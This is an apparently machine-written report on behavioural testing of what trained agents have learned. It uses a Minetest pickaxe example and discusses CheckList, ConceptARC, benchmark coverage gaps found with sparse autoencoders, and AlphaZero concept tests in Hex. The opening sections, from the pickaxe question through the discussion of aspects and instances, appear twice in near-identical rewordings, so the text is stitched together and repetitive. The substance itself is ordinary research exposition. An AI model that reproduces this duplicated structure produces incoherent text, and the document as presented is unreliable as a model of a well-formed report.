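# Testing by behaviour whether an agent has learned a concept, and why the tests cannot cover everything

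## The question and the pickaxe example

Behavioural testing is one way to find out what an agent has learned. An agent here is a trained system that takes in a situation and chooses an action or an answer. The tester puts the agent in chosen situations, watches what it does, and infers whether it has a particular piece of knowledge. Reading the knowledge directly from the agent would be better, but this is hard. Someone with access to a neural network can print out every parameter and still be unable to tell what the network has learned.

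The pickaxe example shows both the method and its weak point. An agent trains in Minetest, an open-source game in which players dig up and place blocks, and an observer asks when during training the agent learned that a pickaxe is a tool. Jaime Ruiz posed this question in *Thoughts on Retrieving Knowledge from Neural Networks* (2019), a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The post came out of a summer programme run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) reports that all attendees had a day to write up ideas they had been thinking about. Ruiz calls the post "a collection of preliminary thoughts" and disclaims any novel findings. It is useful mainly for its example, which is concrete enough to check against a real game.

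In Minetest, which its developers renamed Luanti in 2024, a player keeps items in an inventory, a grid of slots. The grid is eight by four by default, according to *Inventory*, a page of Luanti's players' manual. Identical items can share a slot as a stack, so ninety-nine bronze ingots fit in one slot, but tools do not stack, so two pickaxes need two slots. Most tools also wear out. A pickaxe loses a little of its life when it breaks hard blocks, a small coloured bar under its icon shows the wear, and the pickaxe disappears when the bar is empty.

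Anything the agent learns about tools comes from images and rewards, not words. It learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program receives an observation, picks an action and gets a number, the reward. Training makes the actions that lead to more reward more likely. *Craftium* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024) describes a training platform on the Luanti engine. There, the observation is an image from the agent's point of view, only 64 by 64 pixels in the basic tasks. The action is a combination of key presses and mouse movement. The reward comes from a short script, which in one task gives one point for every piece of tree the agent chops.

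Ruiz's agent was hypothetical in 2019, but researchers can now build something close to it. EleutherAI made its own Minetest training environment for alignment research outside language modelling. In *ARM-FM* (2025), Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues used Craftium and had a language model break diamond mining into stages with a reward for each. Their agent learned to complete the whole sequence of wood, stone, iron and diamond reliably, while a standard agent rewarded only for the final diamond made minimal progress.

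Success of that sort doesn't answer the observer's question, because the rewards are for collecting materials, and an agent could collect them all without ever needing to know that two pickaxes can't share a slot. The agent may not even be able to try stacking them. Malagón and colleagues limited the actions in their basic tasks to those each task needs, which makes learning easier. An agent that can't open its inventory will never try to stack pickaxes, whatever it has learned, so a tester running Ruiz's experiment would have to leave the inventory controls in.

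### From a vague question to a claim about code

Ruiz begins by pointing out that the question "When did it learn that a pickaxe is a tool?" is vague, because it doesn't specify what a tool is or what makes a pickaxe one. In a game, the source code is a natural place to look for the answer. Ruiz assumes, for the sake of argument, that the programmers wrote the game in an object-oriented style, with a class (a template for a kind of thing) named Tool and a subclass named Pickaxe. "A pickaxe is a tool" then means that the Pickaxe class implements all relevant aspects of the Tool class, and the observer wants to know whether the agent has learned those aspects.

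In this report, a concept is a rule that sorts cases and determines how to treat them, such as "tools wear out with use and do not stack". An aspect is one property or consequence of the concept, such as "tools do not stack". An instance is one thing the concept applies to, such as an iron pickaxe or a bronze one.

The real engine comes fairly close to what Ruiz assumed. According to *Items*, part of Luanti's reference for programmers, every item is one of three types: a node (a block that a player can place), a tool, or a craftitem, which has no special properties. Unlike the other two, a tool has a changeable wear value and does not stack. The developers warn that this definition is "purely technical". A game designer may register an item as a craftitem even though players use it as a tool, or the other way round.

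On that definition the concept has two aspects, and neither is breaking stone, the first thing most players would mention about a pickaxe. Luanti's *Tool*, in the players' manual, defines a tool more loosely as an item with "some practical use to interact with the environment", which would include breaking stone. Which aspects the concept has therefore depends heavily on what the word "relevant" covers in Ruiz's formula, and somebody still has to decide that even with the source code.

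Outside games, the tester usually has no source code to consult. Ruiz's other example is the fact that the capital of Mozambique is Maputo. For facts like this, Ruiz suggests using an ontology in place of the code. An ontology is a formal description of the categories in a domain, their properties and the relations between them. Ruiz acknowledges that this adds another layer between the world and the question, and that the ontology may itself leave out something relevant.

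Once the claim is fixed, the tester can check each aspect of it with a test battery, a set of behavioural tests designed together to show whether an agent has a concept. One test might give the agent two pickaxes and a full inventory, so that it has a reason to free a slot, and record whether it tries to put one pickaxe on top of the other. If the agent has learned not to, Ruiz is willing to conclude that it has learned this aspect of the Tool class.

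But the observer asked *when* the agent learned the concept, so the tester would have to run the battery on copies of the network saved at intervals during training. The agent might stop trying to stack pickaxes early on and take far longer to behave as if they wear out. Since the claim is about all relevant aspects, the moment of learning is when the last of them appears in the agent's behaviour. A battery that omits an aspect can therefore put that moment too early, even if every result in it is correct.

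### An untested aspect, an untested instance, an untested circumstance

Ruiz's main objection to the method is that it seems very hard to make sure a battery of tests captures every relevant aspect. For example, an agent that does not try to stack iron pickaxes might still try to stack bronze ones if it found them.

The bronze example does not quite fit the objection, because it changes the instance and tests the same aspect of being a tool as before (tools do not stack). A battery can also fall short in a way the post does not mention, by testing the right aspect on the right instance in only one kind of situation. A battery's coverage is the share of a concept's aspects, instances and circumstances that it tests, and it can be complete in one of these respects and limited in another. It helps to keep these gaps separate because they have different causes and call for different remedies.

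Wear is the obvious aspect that might go untested. An agent could pass every stacking test anyone devised and still treat its pickaxe as if it would never break. It would have had little chance to learn otherwise if its training episodes always ended before a pickaxe broke, or if it trained in the game's Creative Mode, where tools generally do not wear. The remedy is to test for wear, which is convenient because the engine lets a script set any tool's wear to any value. The tester could hand the agent a pickaxe that is about to break, put a fresh one within reach, and see which it takes on a long dig through stone.

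Even in this example, it helps to know the rules in detail. Under Luanti's rules, blocks that the hand can dig do not wear the tool down, so checking whether the agent spares its pickaxe by digging soft ground with its bare hand would reveal nothing about wear.

The bronze pickaxe, Ruiz's own case, is an untested instance. Luanti Wiki's *Mining* lists six pickaxes in Minetest Game, the game that long came with the engine: wooden, stone, steel, bronze, Mese (a fictional mineral) and diamond. Ruiz's iron pickaxe would be a steel one there. An agent could plausibly never have held a bronze one. Minetest Wiki's *Bronze Ingot* explains that players make bronze by combining copper and tin ingots, so an agent that had never done this would have no bronze to make a pickaxe from. If it had made bronze ingots but no bronze pickaxe, all its experience of bronze would be of something that stacks, up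 to ninety-nine at a time. An agent that had come to link stacking with the colour of an icon would then do what Ruiz feared.

The game engine limits every item registered as a tool to one per stack, whatever its material. A test on bronze therefore looks redundant to someone reading the source code, but the agent has learned from images, and a bronze pickaxe is a new image. The network may have learned this limit as a single rule, or as five separate habits for the five pickaxes it has met. If it has learned separate habits, we can't infer from them what it will do with the sixth. I think this is Ruiz's main difficulty.

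## The question and the pickaxe example

Behavioural testing is one way to find out what an agent has learned. An agent here is a trained system that takes in a situation and chooses an action or an answer. The tester puts the agent into chosen situations, watches what it does, and infers whether it has some piece of knowledge. Reading the knowledge directly from the agent's internals would be better, but it is hard. Anyone with access to a neural network can print all of its parameters, but a person cannot work out what the network knows by reading them.

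In *Thoughts on Retrieving Knowledge from Neural Networks* (2019), Jaime Ruiz asks when, during training, an agent learned that a pickaxe is a tool. The agent trains in Minetest, an open-source game in which players dig up and place blocks in a three-dimensional world. The example shows both how to test for a concept by behaviour and the weak point of that method. Ruiz's post appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend, and came out of a summer programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Pace (2019), in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019*, all attendees had a day to write up ideas they had been thinking about. Ruiz calls the post "a collection of preliminary thoughts" and disclaims any novel findings. It is useful mainly for the example, which is concrete enough to check against a real game.

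In Minetest, which its developers renamed Luanti in 2024, a player keeps items in an inventory, a grid of slots (eight by four by default, according to the *Inventory* page of Luanti's players' manual). Identical items stack in a single slot, so ninety-nine bronze ingots fit in one. Tools do not stack, so two pickaxes need two slots. Tools can also wear out. A pickaxe wears slightly when it breaks hard blocks, a small coloured bar under its icon shows the wear, and the pickaxe disappears when the bar is empty.

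The agent gets none of this in words, so anything it learns about tools must come from images and rewards. It learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program receives an observation, picks an action and gets a number, the reward. Training makes the actions that lead to more reward more likely. *Craftium* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024) describes a training platform built on the Luanti engine. The observation is an image from the agent's point of view, only 64 by 64 pixels in the basic tasks, and the action is a combination of key presses and mouse movement. The reward comes from a short script, which in one task gives one point for every tree the agent chops.

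Ruiz's agent was hypothetical in 2019, but researchers can now build something close to it. EleutherAI made its own Minetest training environment for alignment research outside language modelling. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to break the job of mining a diamond on Craftium into stages, with a reward for each. Their agent learned to complete the whole sequence of wood, stone, iron and diamond reliably. A standard agent rewarded only for the final diamond made minimal progress.

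This kind of success doesn't answer the observer's question. The rewards are for collecting materials, and an agent could collect them all without ever being in a situation where it mattered that two pickaxes can't share a slot. To make learning easier, Malagón and colleagues also limit the actions in each basic task to those the task needs, so an agent may have no way to open its inventory. Such an agent will never try to stack pickaxes, whatever it has learned, so anyone running Ruiz's experiment would have to leave the inventory controls in.

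### From a vague question to a claim about code

Ruiz begins by pointing out that it is vague to ask when an agent learned that a pickaxe is a tool. The question leaves open what a tool is and what makes a pickaxe one. In a game, a natural place to look for the answer is the source code. Ruiz assumes, for the sake of argument, that the programmers wrote the game in an object-oriented style, with a class (a template for a kind of thing) named Tool and a subclass named Pickaxe. "A pickaxe is a tool" then means that the Pickaxe class implements all relevant aspects of the Tool class. The observer wants to know whether the agent has learned those aspects.

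In this example, "tool" is a concept, meaning a rule that sorts cases and determines how to treat them. An aspect is any property or consequence that belongs to the concept, such as "tools do not stack" or "tools wear out with use". An instance is a thing the concept applies to, such as an iron pickaxe or a bronze one.

The real engine comes fairly close to what Ruiz assumed. According to Luanti's *Items*, part of the reference for programmers, every item is one of three types: a node (a block that a player can place), a tool, or a craftitem, which has no special properties. Unlike the other two types, a tool has a changeable wear value and does not stack. The developers warn that the definition is "purely technical". A game designer may register as a craftitem something that players use as a tool, or the other way round.

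On that definition the concept has two aspects, and neither is breaking stone, which most players would mention first about a pickaxe. The players' manual has a looser definition. Luanti's *Tool* defines a tool as an item with "some practical use to interact with the environment", which would include breaking stone. So which aspects count depends heavily on the word "relevant" in Ruiz's formula, and somebody still has to decide what that word covers, even with the source code.

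Outside games, the tester usually has no source code to consult. For facts like Ruiz's other example, that the capital of Mozambique is Maputo, the post suggests using an ontology in place of the code. An ontology is a formal description of the categories in a domain, their properties and the relations between them. Ruiz acknowledges that this is risky because the ontology adds another layer between the world and the question, and may itself leave out something relevant.

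Once the claim is definite, the tester can test each aspect of it in turn. A test battery is a set of behavioural tests that together should show whether an agent has a concept. In one test, the tester might give the agent two pickaxes and fill the rest of its inventory, so that it has a reason to free a slot, then record whether it tries to stack the pickaxes. If it has learned not to, Ruiz is willing to conclude that it has learned this aspect of the Tool class.

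The observer asked *when*, though, so the tester would have to save copies of the network at intervals during training and run the battery on each. The agent might stop trying to stack pickaxes early on but take far longer to behave as if they wear out. Since the claim is about all relevant aspects, the agent has learned the concept only once it has learned the last of them. A battery that omits an aspect can therefore put the moment of learning too early, even if every result in it is sound.

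### Aspects, instances and circumstances

Ruiz's main objection is that it seems very hard to make sure a battery of tests captures every relevant aspect. For example, an agent that does not try to stack iron pickaxes might still try to stack bronze ones if it found them.

The bronze example does not quite fit the objection, because it introduces a new instance of a tool, not a further aspect of being one. The aspect is still that tools do not stack. The post does not mention that a battery can also fall short by testing the right aspect on the right instance in only one kind of situation. These gaps have different causes and need different remedies. A battery's coverage is the share of a concept's aspects, instances and circumstances that it tests, and it can be complete in one of these respects and thin in another.

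Wear is the obvious aspect that the tests might miss. An agent could pass every possible stacking test and still treat its pickaxe as if it will never wear out. It would have had little chance to learn otherwise if its training episodes always ended before a pickaxe broke, or if it trained in the game's Creative Mode, where tools generally do not wear. A test for wear is easy to set up because a script can set how worn a tool is. The tester could give the agent a pickaxe that is about to break, put a new one within reach, and see which it takes on a long dig through stone.

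Even here, it helps to know the rules in detail. According to Luanti, blocks that the hand can dig do not wear down the tool, so testing whether the agent digs soft ground with its bare hand to spare its pickaxe would not show whether it has learned about wear.

Ruiz's own case, the bronze pickaxe, is an untested instance. Luanti Wiki's *Mining* lists six pickaxes in Minetest Game, the game that long came with the engine: wooden, stone, steel, bronze, Mese (a fictional mineral) and diamond. Ruiz's iron pickaxe would be a steel one there. An agent might easily never have held a bronze one. Minetest Wiki's *Bronze Ingot* explains that players make bronze by combining copper and tin ingots, so an agent that never combined them would have no bronze to make a pickaxe from. An agent that made bronze ingots but nothing from them would know bronze only as something that stacks, up to ninety-nine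 at a time. If that agent had come to link stacking with the colour of an icon, it would do what Ruiz feared.

Testing the agent on a bronze pickaxe is useful because it learned from images, and a bronze pickaxe is a new image. The game engine limits every tool to one per stack, whatever its material, but the agent has not read the source code. Its network may have learned a single rule for all pickaxes, or five separate habits for the five it has seen. If it learned separate habits, they do not determine what it will do with a sixth pickaxe.

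Now suppose the battery covers stacking and wear on all six pickaxes, but only in the player's own inventory. Chests have inventories too, and players move stacks between the two. The same rule applies in a chest, though the screen may look different. Items also combine outside inventories. According to Luanti's *Items* (the page for players, not the one for programmers), stacks of the same item that lie in the same spot on the ground merge into one object, up to the stack limit. In games that allow repairs, a player who puts two worn tools of the same kind into the crafting grid, the part of the menu for making things, gets one repaired tool back. An agent with the rule "never put two pickaxes together" would pass in the inventory and in the chest, but it would fail at the crafting grid, where a player repairs worn pickaxes by putting two together.

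In a game with published rules, missing aspects are probably the easiest of these gaps to close, because the tester can work through the documentation. Instances can also be listed, but the list is open-ended because anyone can add new tools to the game with a small script. The tester has no such list for circumstances.

### What more tests would not fix

Ruiz also says that the number of tests could be very large, but gives no figure. The number could be large because each aspect may need a test on each instance in each circumstance, unless the tester has a reason to skip it.

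Another objection to the tests would apply even if running them took no effort. The original aim was to retrieve knowledge from the network itself, much as one might in principle find the fact about Maputo by examining a brain, but the tests only measure behaviour. This matters little to an observer who wants to know how the agent will handle pickaxes, provided the tests have good coverage, but an observer who wants to know what the network has stored can only infer it from the results. Ruiz's alternative is a structure-preserving mapping between the network's learned model and the Pickaxe and Tool classes. It would need no tests, but it leaves open how to define the mapping and what structure it should preserve.

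A network may also hold a great deal of knowledge that nobody asks about. Ruiz illustrates this with a scene from the comedy series *Red vs. Blue*, in which one character learns that another could have switched off a bomb at any time but kept quiet because nobody asked. This problem differs from poor coverage, which concerns cases of a concept that the tester already has in mind. It doesn't affect the answer about pickaxes, but it applies to any method that starts from a list of questions, including methods that examine the network's internals. Ruiz considers it most serious where people need a network to be completely transparent.

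## Listing what the concept involves

Before building a battery of tests for the concept "tool", a tester has to list what being a tool involves. This is unusually easy in Minetest because the developers have published the rules.

### When a specification exists

Ruiz gave stacking as an example of an aspect. Every item in the game has a maximum stack size. Luanti's *Definition tables*, a reference for people who write games on the engine, gives a default of 99, and designers can choose any number from 1 upwards. Tools have a limit of 1, but a designer can give an ordinary item the same limit, so an item that doesn't stack isn't necessarily a tool. An agent that keeps its pickaxes apart may only have learned that some items take up a whole slot.

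Wear is a better sign that an item is a tool. According to Luanti's documentation, it is the only really unique thing about tools. The engine stores wear as a whole number from 0, for a new tool, to 65,535. For every other kind of item, it is always 0. The repair recipe also works only on tools.

The concept also includes what players use tools for. The engine sorts blocks into groups, such as "cracky" blocks like stone and "crumbly" ones like dirt. Luanti's *Tool Capabilities* explains how a designer sets which groups an item can dig, how fast, up to what level of difficulty, and how much damage the item does as a weapon. Despite the name, any item can have these capabilities, though only tools wear out from using them.

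| Property | Rule for tools | Can other items have it? | Behaviour that would suggest the agent has learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack size | Always one | Yes | Leaves two pickaxes in separate slots when it needs space |
| Wear | Rises with use until the tool breaks | No | Takes the newer pickaxe on a long dig |
| Repair | Two worn tools of a kind make one better one | No | Combines two worn pickaxes when it has no materials for a new one |
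| Digging | Speed and limits depend on the group of block | Yes | Uses a pickaxe on stone and a shovel on dirt |
| Damage | A blow does full damage only after a set interval | Yes | Waits between blows |

A battery of stacking tests covers the top row and misses the other four, including both properties that only tools have.

The five rows may not all belong on the list. The players' manual counts buckets and screwdrivers as tools, though neither is for breaking stone. Breaking stone is therefore part of what makes something a pickaxe, and an agent could be very good at it without any general idea of a tool. If the question is whether the agent knows that a pickaxe *is a tool*, the tester should also check that it treats shovels and swords the same way where the same rules apply.

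The tester also has to decide how much detail to ask for. The number of blocks a tool can dig before it breaks triples with each step down in the block's level. In Luanti's worked example, a tool lasts 20 blocks at the highest level it can dig, 60 at the next level down and 180 at the one below that. An agent might behave as if pickaxes wear out but know nothing about the tripling. Most people would probably still say it has learned about wear, but the tester can't settle this from the specification, because it includes both facts.

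Even the entry "tools wear out" has exceptions, because a designer can give a tool infinite uses. The Luanti page for the add-on *More Pickaxes* lists a "Diamond Paxel" that never breaks. An agent that has learned to treat the paxel as unbreakable would fail a test that expects every tool to wear out, but only because the list is wrong.

The materials need checking too. Ruiz calls Minetest Game's steel pickaxe an iron one, which is natural because a furnace in the game turns iron lumps into steel ingots, according to Luanti Wiki's *Games/Minetest Game/Smelting*. A person would hardly notice the difference, but if a test script used the name "iron pickaxe", the agent could end up with the placeholder that the engine uses for unregistered items. The tester would then record the agent's behaviour as a result about pickaxes.

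Materials also affect how easily an agent can learn about wear. According to Minetest Wiki's *Axe*, which covers the same six materials, a wooden axe chops 30 wooden planks before it breaks and a diamond one chops 810. If pickaxes differ as much, an agent that trained mostly with diamond ones may never have seen one break. The same page lists the steel axe as slightly faster than the bronze one (0.50 seconds against 0.58), but Luanti Wiki's general account of mining tools ranks bronze above steel. A tester who needs to know which is right can time the tools in the game.

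### When nobody has written the rules

The tester can't do this for most concepts, because there is no program to run. Ruiz uses an ontology instead of code. For the fact that Maputo is the capital of Mozambique, the ontology might contain countries, cities, a relation called "capital of", and a few rules: a capital is a city, it lies inside its country, and each country has one. The tester can use each rule to write questions. Does the agent place Maputo in Mozambique? If it learns that an embassy is in the capital, does it infer that the embassy is in Maputo?

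An ontology that gives each country exactly one capital will produce no questions about countries with several, such as South Africa, which has three. It may also lead the tester to mark a correct answer about South Africa as wrong.

If an ontology omits an aspect of a concept, the test results will not reveal the omission, whereas a wrong answer would at least show up in them and someone might look into it. Suppose a concept has ten aspects and the ontology contains eight of them. A tester who writes a test for each entry will report full coverage, when the true figure is 80 per cent, and adding more tests for the eight known aspects would not help. Minetest's source code, by contrast, determines the game's rules, so a tester who suspects that the documentation is incomplete can experiment with the game. An ontology only describes something that exists independently of it, so somebody has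 to think of looking for a missing aspect in order to find it.

### Listing capabilities: CheckList

People who build test batteries often skip the formal ontology and rely on their own judgement, with some structure to help them. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced one such structure, CheckList, in *Beyond Accuracy*, for programs that process language. They took the idea from software engineering, where testers often check what a program does without looking at how it works. CheckList is a grid with general linguistic capabilities, such as handling negation, along one side and three types of test along the other. The tester tries to think of tests for each cell, and a software tool then generates many variants of each test.

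Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) define the three types exactly in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*. They define a test case as a list of inputs and an expectation function, which takes the model's outputs for all the inputs and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure.

- A **minimum functionality test** has one input with a known right answer. Given "The movie was not good", a program that classifies opinions should answer "negative".
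- An **invariance test** has an original input and one or more altered versions, and the model passes if its answer is the same for all of them. Changing "Mary" to "Maria" in "I do not like Mary's favourite movie" should make no difference.
- A **directional expectation test** also compares an original with altered versions, but here the alteration should push the output in a particular direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, the tester might add a complaint to a review and require that the program become no more confident that the review is positive.

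Only the minimum functionality test needs a right answer. For the other two types, the tester only has to know how the answers should be related, which is often easier. For pickaxes, the tester could check minimum functionality by seeing whether the agent keeps two pickaxes apart. To test invariance, the tester could change the colour of a pickaxe's icon and check that the agent still keeps the two apart, which is close to Ruiz's worry about bronze. For a directional test, the tester could make a pickaxe more and more worn and check that the agent becomes no more willing to take it on a long dig.

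Ribeiro and colleagues have some evidence that the grid helps people think of tests. In one user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. In another, a team responsible for a commercial sentiment analysis model found new bugs that it could act on with CheckList, even though it had already tested the model extensively. The second study also shows how much an experienced team can miss. We can't know from these studies how many bugs remained after CheckList.

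A grid makes empty cells easy to see, but not missing rows. A row can also be incomplete. Luz de Araujo and Roth point out that the CheckList suite for sentiment analysis tests whether changing a person's name affects the answer but has no such test for the names of organisations, though the requirement is just as reasonable.

The three types of test have lasted better than the language models of 2020. Luz de Araujo and Roth built on them in a study of what happens when developers train a model on the test suite itself. They also adopted a finer arrangement of the list from Röttger and colleagues (2021), in which a broad class such as negation contains specific functionalities, such as "negation of positive statement should be negative", and each functionality contains individual test cases. They can then hold out a functionality or a whole class from training and use the model's performance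 on it to estimate performance on phenomena that nobody has listed. The estimate is useful, but the held-out items come from the same list, and the phenomena its writers overlooked may differ in kind from those they included.

### Varying one concept: ConceptARC

CheckList spreads its tests over many capabilities, whereas *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) takes one concept at a time and varies how it appears. Its puzzles follow the format of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019. The solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

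ConceptARC has 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "count" and "extend to boundary". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 grids. The puzzles within a concept vary. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape. In another, it keeps the lines with the same orientation. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical and only the left half if they are not. A program could solve any one of these with a trick that has little to do with sameness, but that trick is unlikely to work on most of the ten. Moskvichev and colleagues therefore regard success across a whole group as strong evidence that a solver has the concept.

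They wrote the puzzles by hand, from their own intuitions about the concepts. They doubted that a program could generate interesting variations unless it already understood the concept in a general way, and the aim of building such a program had inspired the benchmark. So whoever writes the instances must already have the concept, and the range of instances depends on that person's imagination.

Having people attempt the puzzles is a partial check. Moskvichev and colleagues tested 415 people online, and average accuracy ranged from 83 to 97 per cent, depending on the concept. If most people solve a puzzle, its rule is probably one that people recognise, and the puzzle belongs on the list. The studies also found a few puzzles with more than one reasonable answer, and a few that can be solved by copying the input. But people can only attempt the puzzles that exist, so their scores don't show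 which variations are missing.

An omission can also start well before anyone writes a puzzle. Chollet drew on a theory in developmental psychology that humans have innate or very early knowledge of objects, small numbers, basic geometry, and agents that pursue goals. ARC assumes knowledge of the first three and leaves out agents and goals. Moskvichev and colleagues chose their 16 concepts from those that matter in ARC's puzzles, and none concerns agents and goals either. They made this restriction deliberately and describe it openly, but an accidental omission in an ontology would reach the finished battery in the same way.

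At the time, the machines did far worse than people. GPT-4, then a leading language model, scored between 3 and 33 per cent depending on the concept, and the best program from an earlier ARC competition scored between 23 and 77 per cent. Newer models do much better, and in later work on ConceptARC, models have also been asked to state the rule behind each answer.

### How much the lists leave out

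Construct validity is how well a test measures what it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to see how the makers of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) deal with it. They warn that a weak link between a benchmark's tasks and the phenomenon it is meant to measure can go unnoticed and lead to poorly supported scientific claims. They call for better practice and reporting, and provide a checklist for benchmark makers. The review covers how benchmark makers justify their choice of tasks, but doesn't measure what any particular benchmark omits.

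*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two standard ideas about validity to fifty-six benchmarks. Convergent validity means that tests of the same thing should agree, and discriminant validity means that tests of different things should not agree too closely. If two sets of tests for the same concept rank agents very differently, at least one set may have left out something important. But two sets that omit the same part of the concept could still agree perfectly.

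A more direct way to find omissions is to get a second list from a source other than the tester. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, got theirs from inside a language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. An automatic method labels each feature in words. Bohacek and colleagues call the features "concepts", but many are closer to topics, such as the one labelled "English Premier League football discussions, especially about Manchester teams".

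They ran each benchmark question through the model and averaged each feature's activity over the length of the question, so that long questions didn't dominate. They added up these averages over the benchmark, then divided each feature's total by the average total across all features. A score of 1 means that a feature is as active as the average feature in that benchmark, and a score of 0 means that it is never active. They then averaged each feature's scores over ten benchmarks, weighting each benchmark equally, and called a feature missing if the result was almost zero.

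The dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B has more than 45,000 features, and 314 of them (about 1 per cent) were missing from all ten benchmarks. These included "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". Nine of the ten benchmarks each missed at least 30 per cent of the features.

Neither figure is a good estimate of how incomplete the benchmarks are. The 30 per cent figure overstates the problem, because a set of maths problems isn't expected to cover unrelated topics such as table manners. When Bohacek and colleagues had a language model judge which features were relevant to each benchmark, the share ranged from about 5 to 35 per cent. The 1 per cent figure probably understates the problem, because a feature can be active without the question testing anything about it. For example, a sum about football tickets may well activate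 a football feature, but solving it requires no knowledge of football.

The individual gaps are more informative. AGI Eval, a reasoning benchmark, had nothing that activated the feature "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence". Social IQA, which is about social situations, lacked "Instructions about how someone should behave or what qualities to embody". One gap can be checked without trusting the features. In SWE-Bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, compilation and computer security ranked among the least represented topics, and none of the twelve software projects it draws on is a compiler or a security project.

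Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only find gaps for things that the model represents in some way, which is a serious limitation for the pickaxe question. If a Minetest agent has never learned anything about wear, it will have no feature for wear, and the search will not reveal that the battery lacks a wear test, even though this agent would fail one. A tester could borrow features from another agent that has seen many pickaxes break. Bohacek and colleagues tried something similar. They analysed the benchmarks with features from a different model, Gemma 2 2B, and found broadly similar themes, though the individual features did not match one to one. Borrowed features would help only if the other agent had learned the missing aspect and the tester recognised from the feature's label that it belongs to the concept.

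## What a pass or a failure shows

The tester has to turn each aspect on the list into a situation in which an agent that has learned it would act differently from one that hasn't. Psychologists call this operationalisation. In the stacking test, the agent has two pickaxes and a full inventory, and a diamond on the ground could give it a reason to make room. The agent fails if it tries to stack the pickaxes and passes if it doesn't.

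Something other than the concept could explain a pass or a failure, and this is called a confound. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent has learned that pickaxes don't stack. If the tester only watches ordinary play and counts attempts to stack them, an agent that never holds two at once will have a perfect record. Giving it two pickaxes removes that explanation, but the agent may still pass because it ignores its inventory altogether. An agent that fails may have learned that pickaxes don't stack and try it anyway, because a wasted move has no penalty.

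Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to machine learning and describe how tests in psychology have misled in both directions. In a common test of whether animals grasp "same" and "different", the animal sees a pair of matching shapes and must choose another matching pair over a mismatched one. Some animals were responding to how much variety a set of items contained, which doesn't require reasoning about how the items are related. With children, the usual worry is that they will fail a test despite having the concept. A child who doesn't search for a hidden toy may just be distracted or uninterested, and psychologists have long argued about when children learn that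 hidden objects still exist.

Vegner and colleagues hold that a result is evidence about a capacity only if the test requires that capacity. This seems too strict, because a flawed test can still be informative. Suppose that 95 per cent of agents with the concept pass a stacking test, and 80 per cent of agents without it do too. After a pass, a tester who started at even odds should be only 54 per cent confident that the agent has the concept, so a pass is very weak evidence. But after a failure, the tester should be 80 per cent confident that the agent lacks it.

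To interpret a pass, the tester needs some idea of how often agents without the concept would pass. One way to check is to run an agent that acts at random. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), which describes a 3D world for testing agents on tasks like those in animal research, supplies random agents for this purpose. In Minetest, an agent that pressed keys at random would rarely drag one pickaxe exactly onto another, so it would pass the stacking test almost every time. The tester could also require the agent to pick up the diamond, which would make the test harder to pass by accident, but then an agent with no interest in diamonds would fail.

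### Forcing the right move in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, faced the same difficulties with a much stronger agent. They studied AlphaZero in Hex, a board game in which two players take turns filling hexagonal cells. One player tries to build an unbroken chain from top to bottom, and the other from left to right. Pieces stay where they are placed, and there are no draws.

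AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. The network takes in the board, estimates who will win and suggests moves. The search uses this output to choose a move, and training adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to the search's choices. Lovering and colleagues tested 21 checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) of a strong player that Andy Jones had already trained for a 9-by-9 board.

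The nine concepts come from guides to the game. Seven are patterns that help a player connect pieces or hold off an attack. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces of the same colour with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the player connects the pieces by filling the other. The remaining two are about cells that aren't worth filling. A dead cell can't affect who wins, whichever player fills it. A captured cell is one that a player can make dead, because if the opponent plays there, the player has a reply that makes the move useless.

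To test the bridge, Lovering and colleagues placed the pattern somewhere on the board and connected it to the player's two edges. They gave the opponent a chain leading up to the bridge, so that breaking through would win the game, and added enough random pieces to make the position legal. The opponent then played into the bridge, and the agent could either fill the other empty cell and win or play elsewhere and lose. The researchers made 100 such boards for each concept. For dead and captured cells, the agent played against itself from the test position and failed if it ever filled the cell being tested.

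The test boards needed a threatening chain for the opponent because AlphaZero has no incentive to win quickly. It gets the same reward for a win in one move as for a win in ten. The appendix to *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* includes a position in which one move wins immediately and another guarantees a win on the next turn. Over 100 runs, the search usually gave the slower move the higher probability. From another nearly finished game, the agent took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. When Lovering and colleagues tried test boards without the opponent's chain, the pass rate was lower. They attribute this to AlphaZero taking longer routes to victory. If so, a failure on these boards doesn't necessarily mean that the agent didn't recognise the expected move as a winning one.

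By the end of training, the agent could use all seven helpful patterns to win, but it still failed about a quarter of the tests on dead and captured cells. It may not have learned which cells are dead, or it may have been in positions where a wasted move made no difference. Lovering and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, and describe AlphaZero as "either blind or agnostic" to some winning moves.

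In a forced version of the dead-cell test, the agent would lose unless it made one particular move. A pass would only show that the agent found that move, because every other move would lose, including moves to cells that aren't dead. The tester would have to look at the agent's mistakes instead, and check whether it chose dead cells less often than other losing ones.

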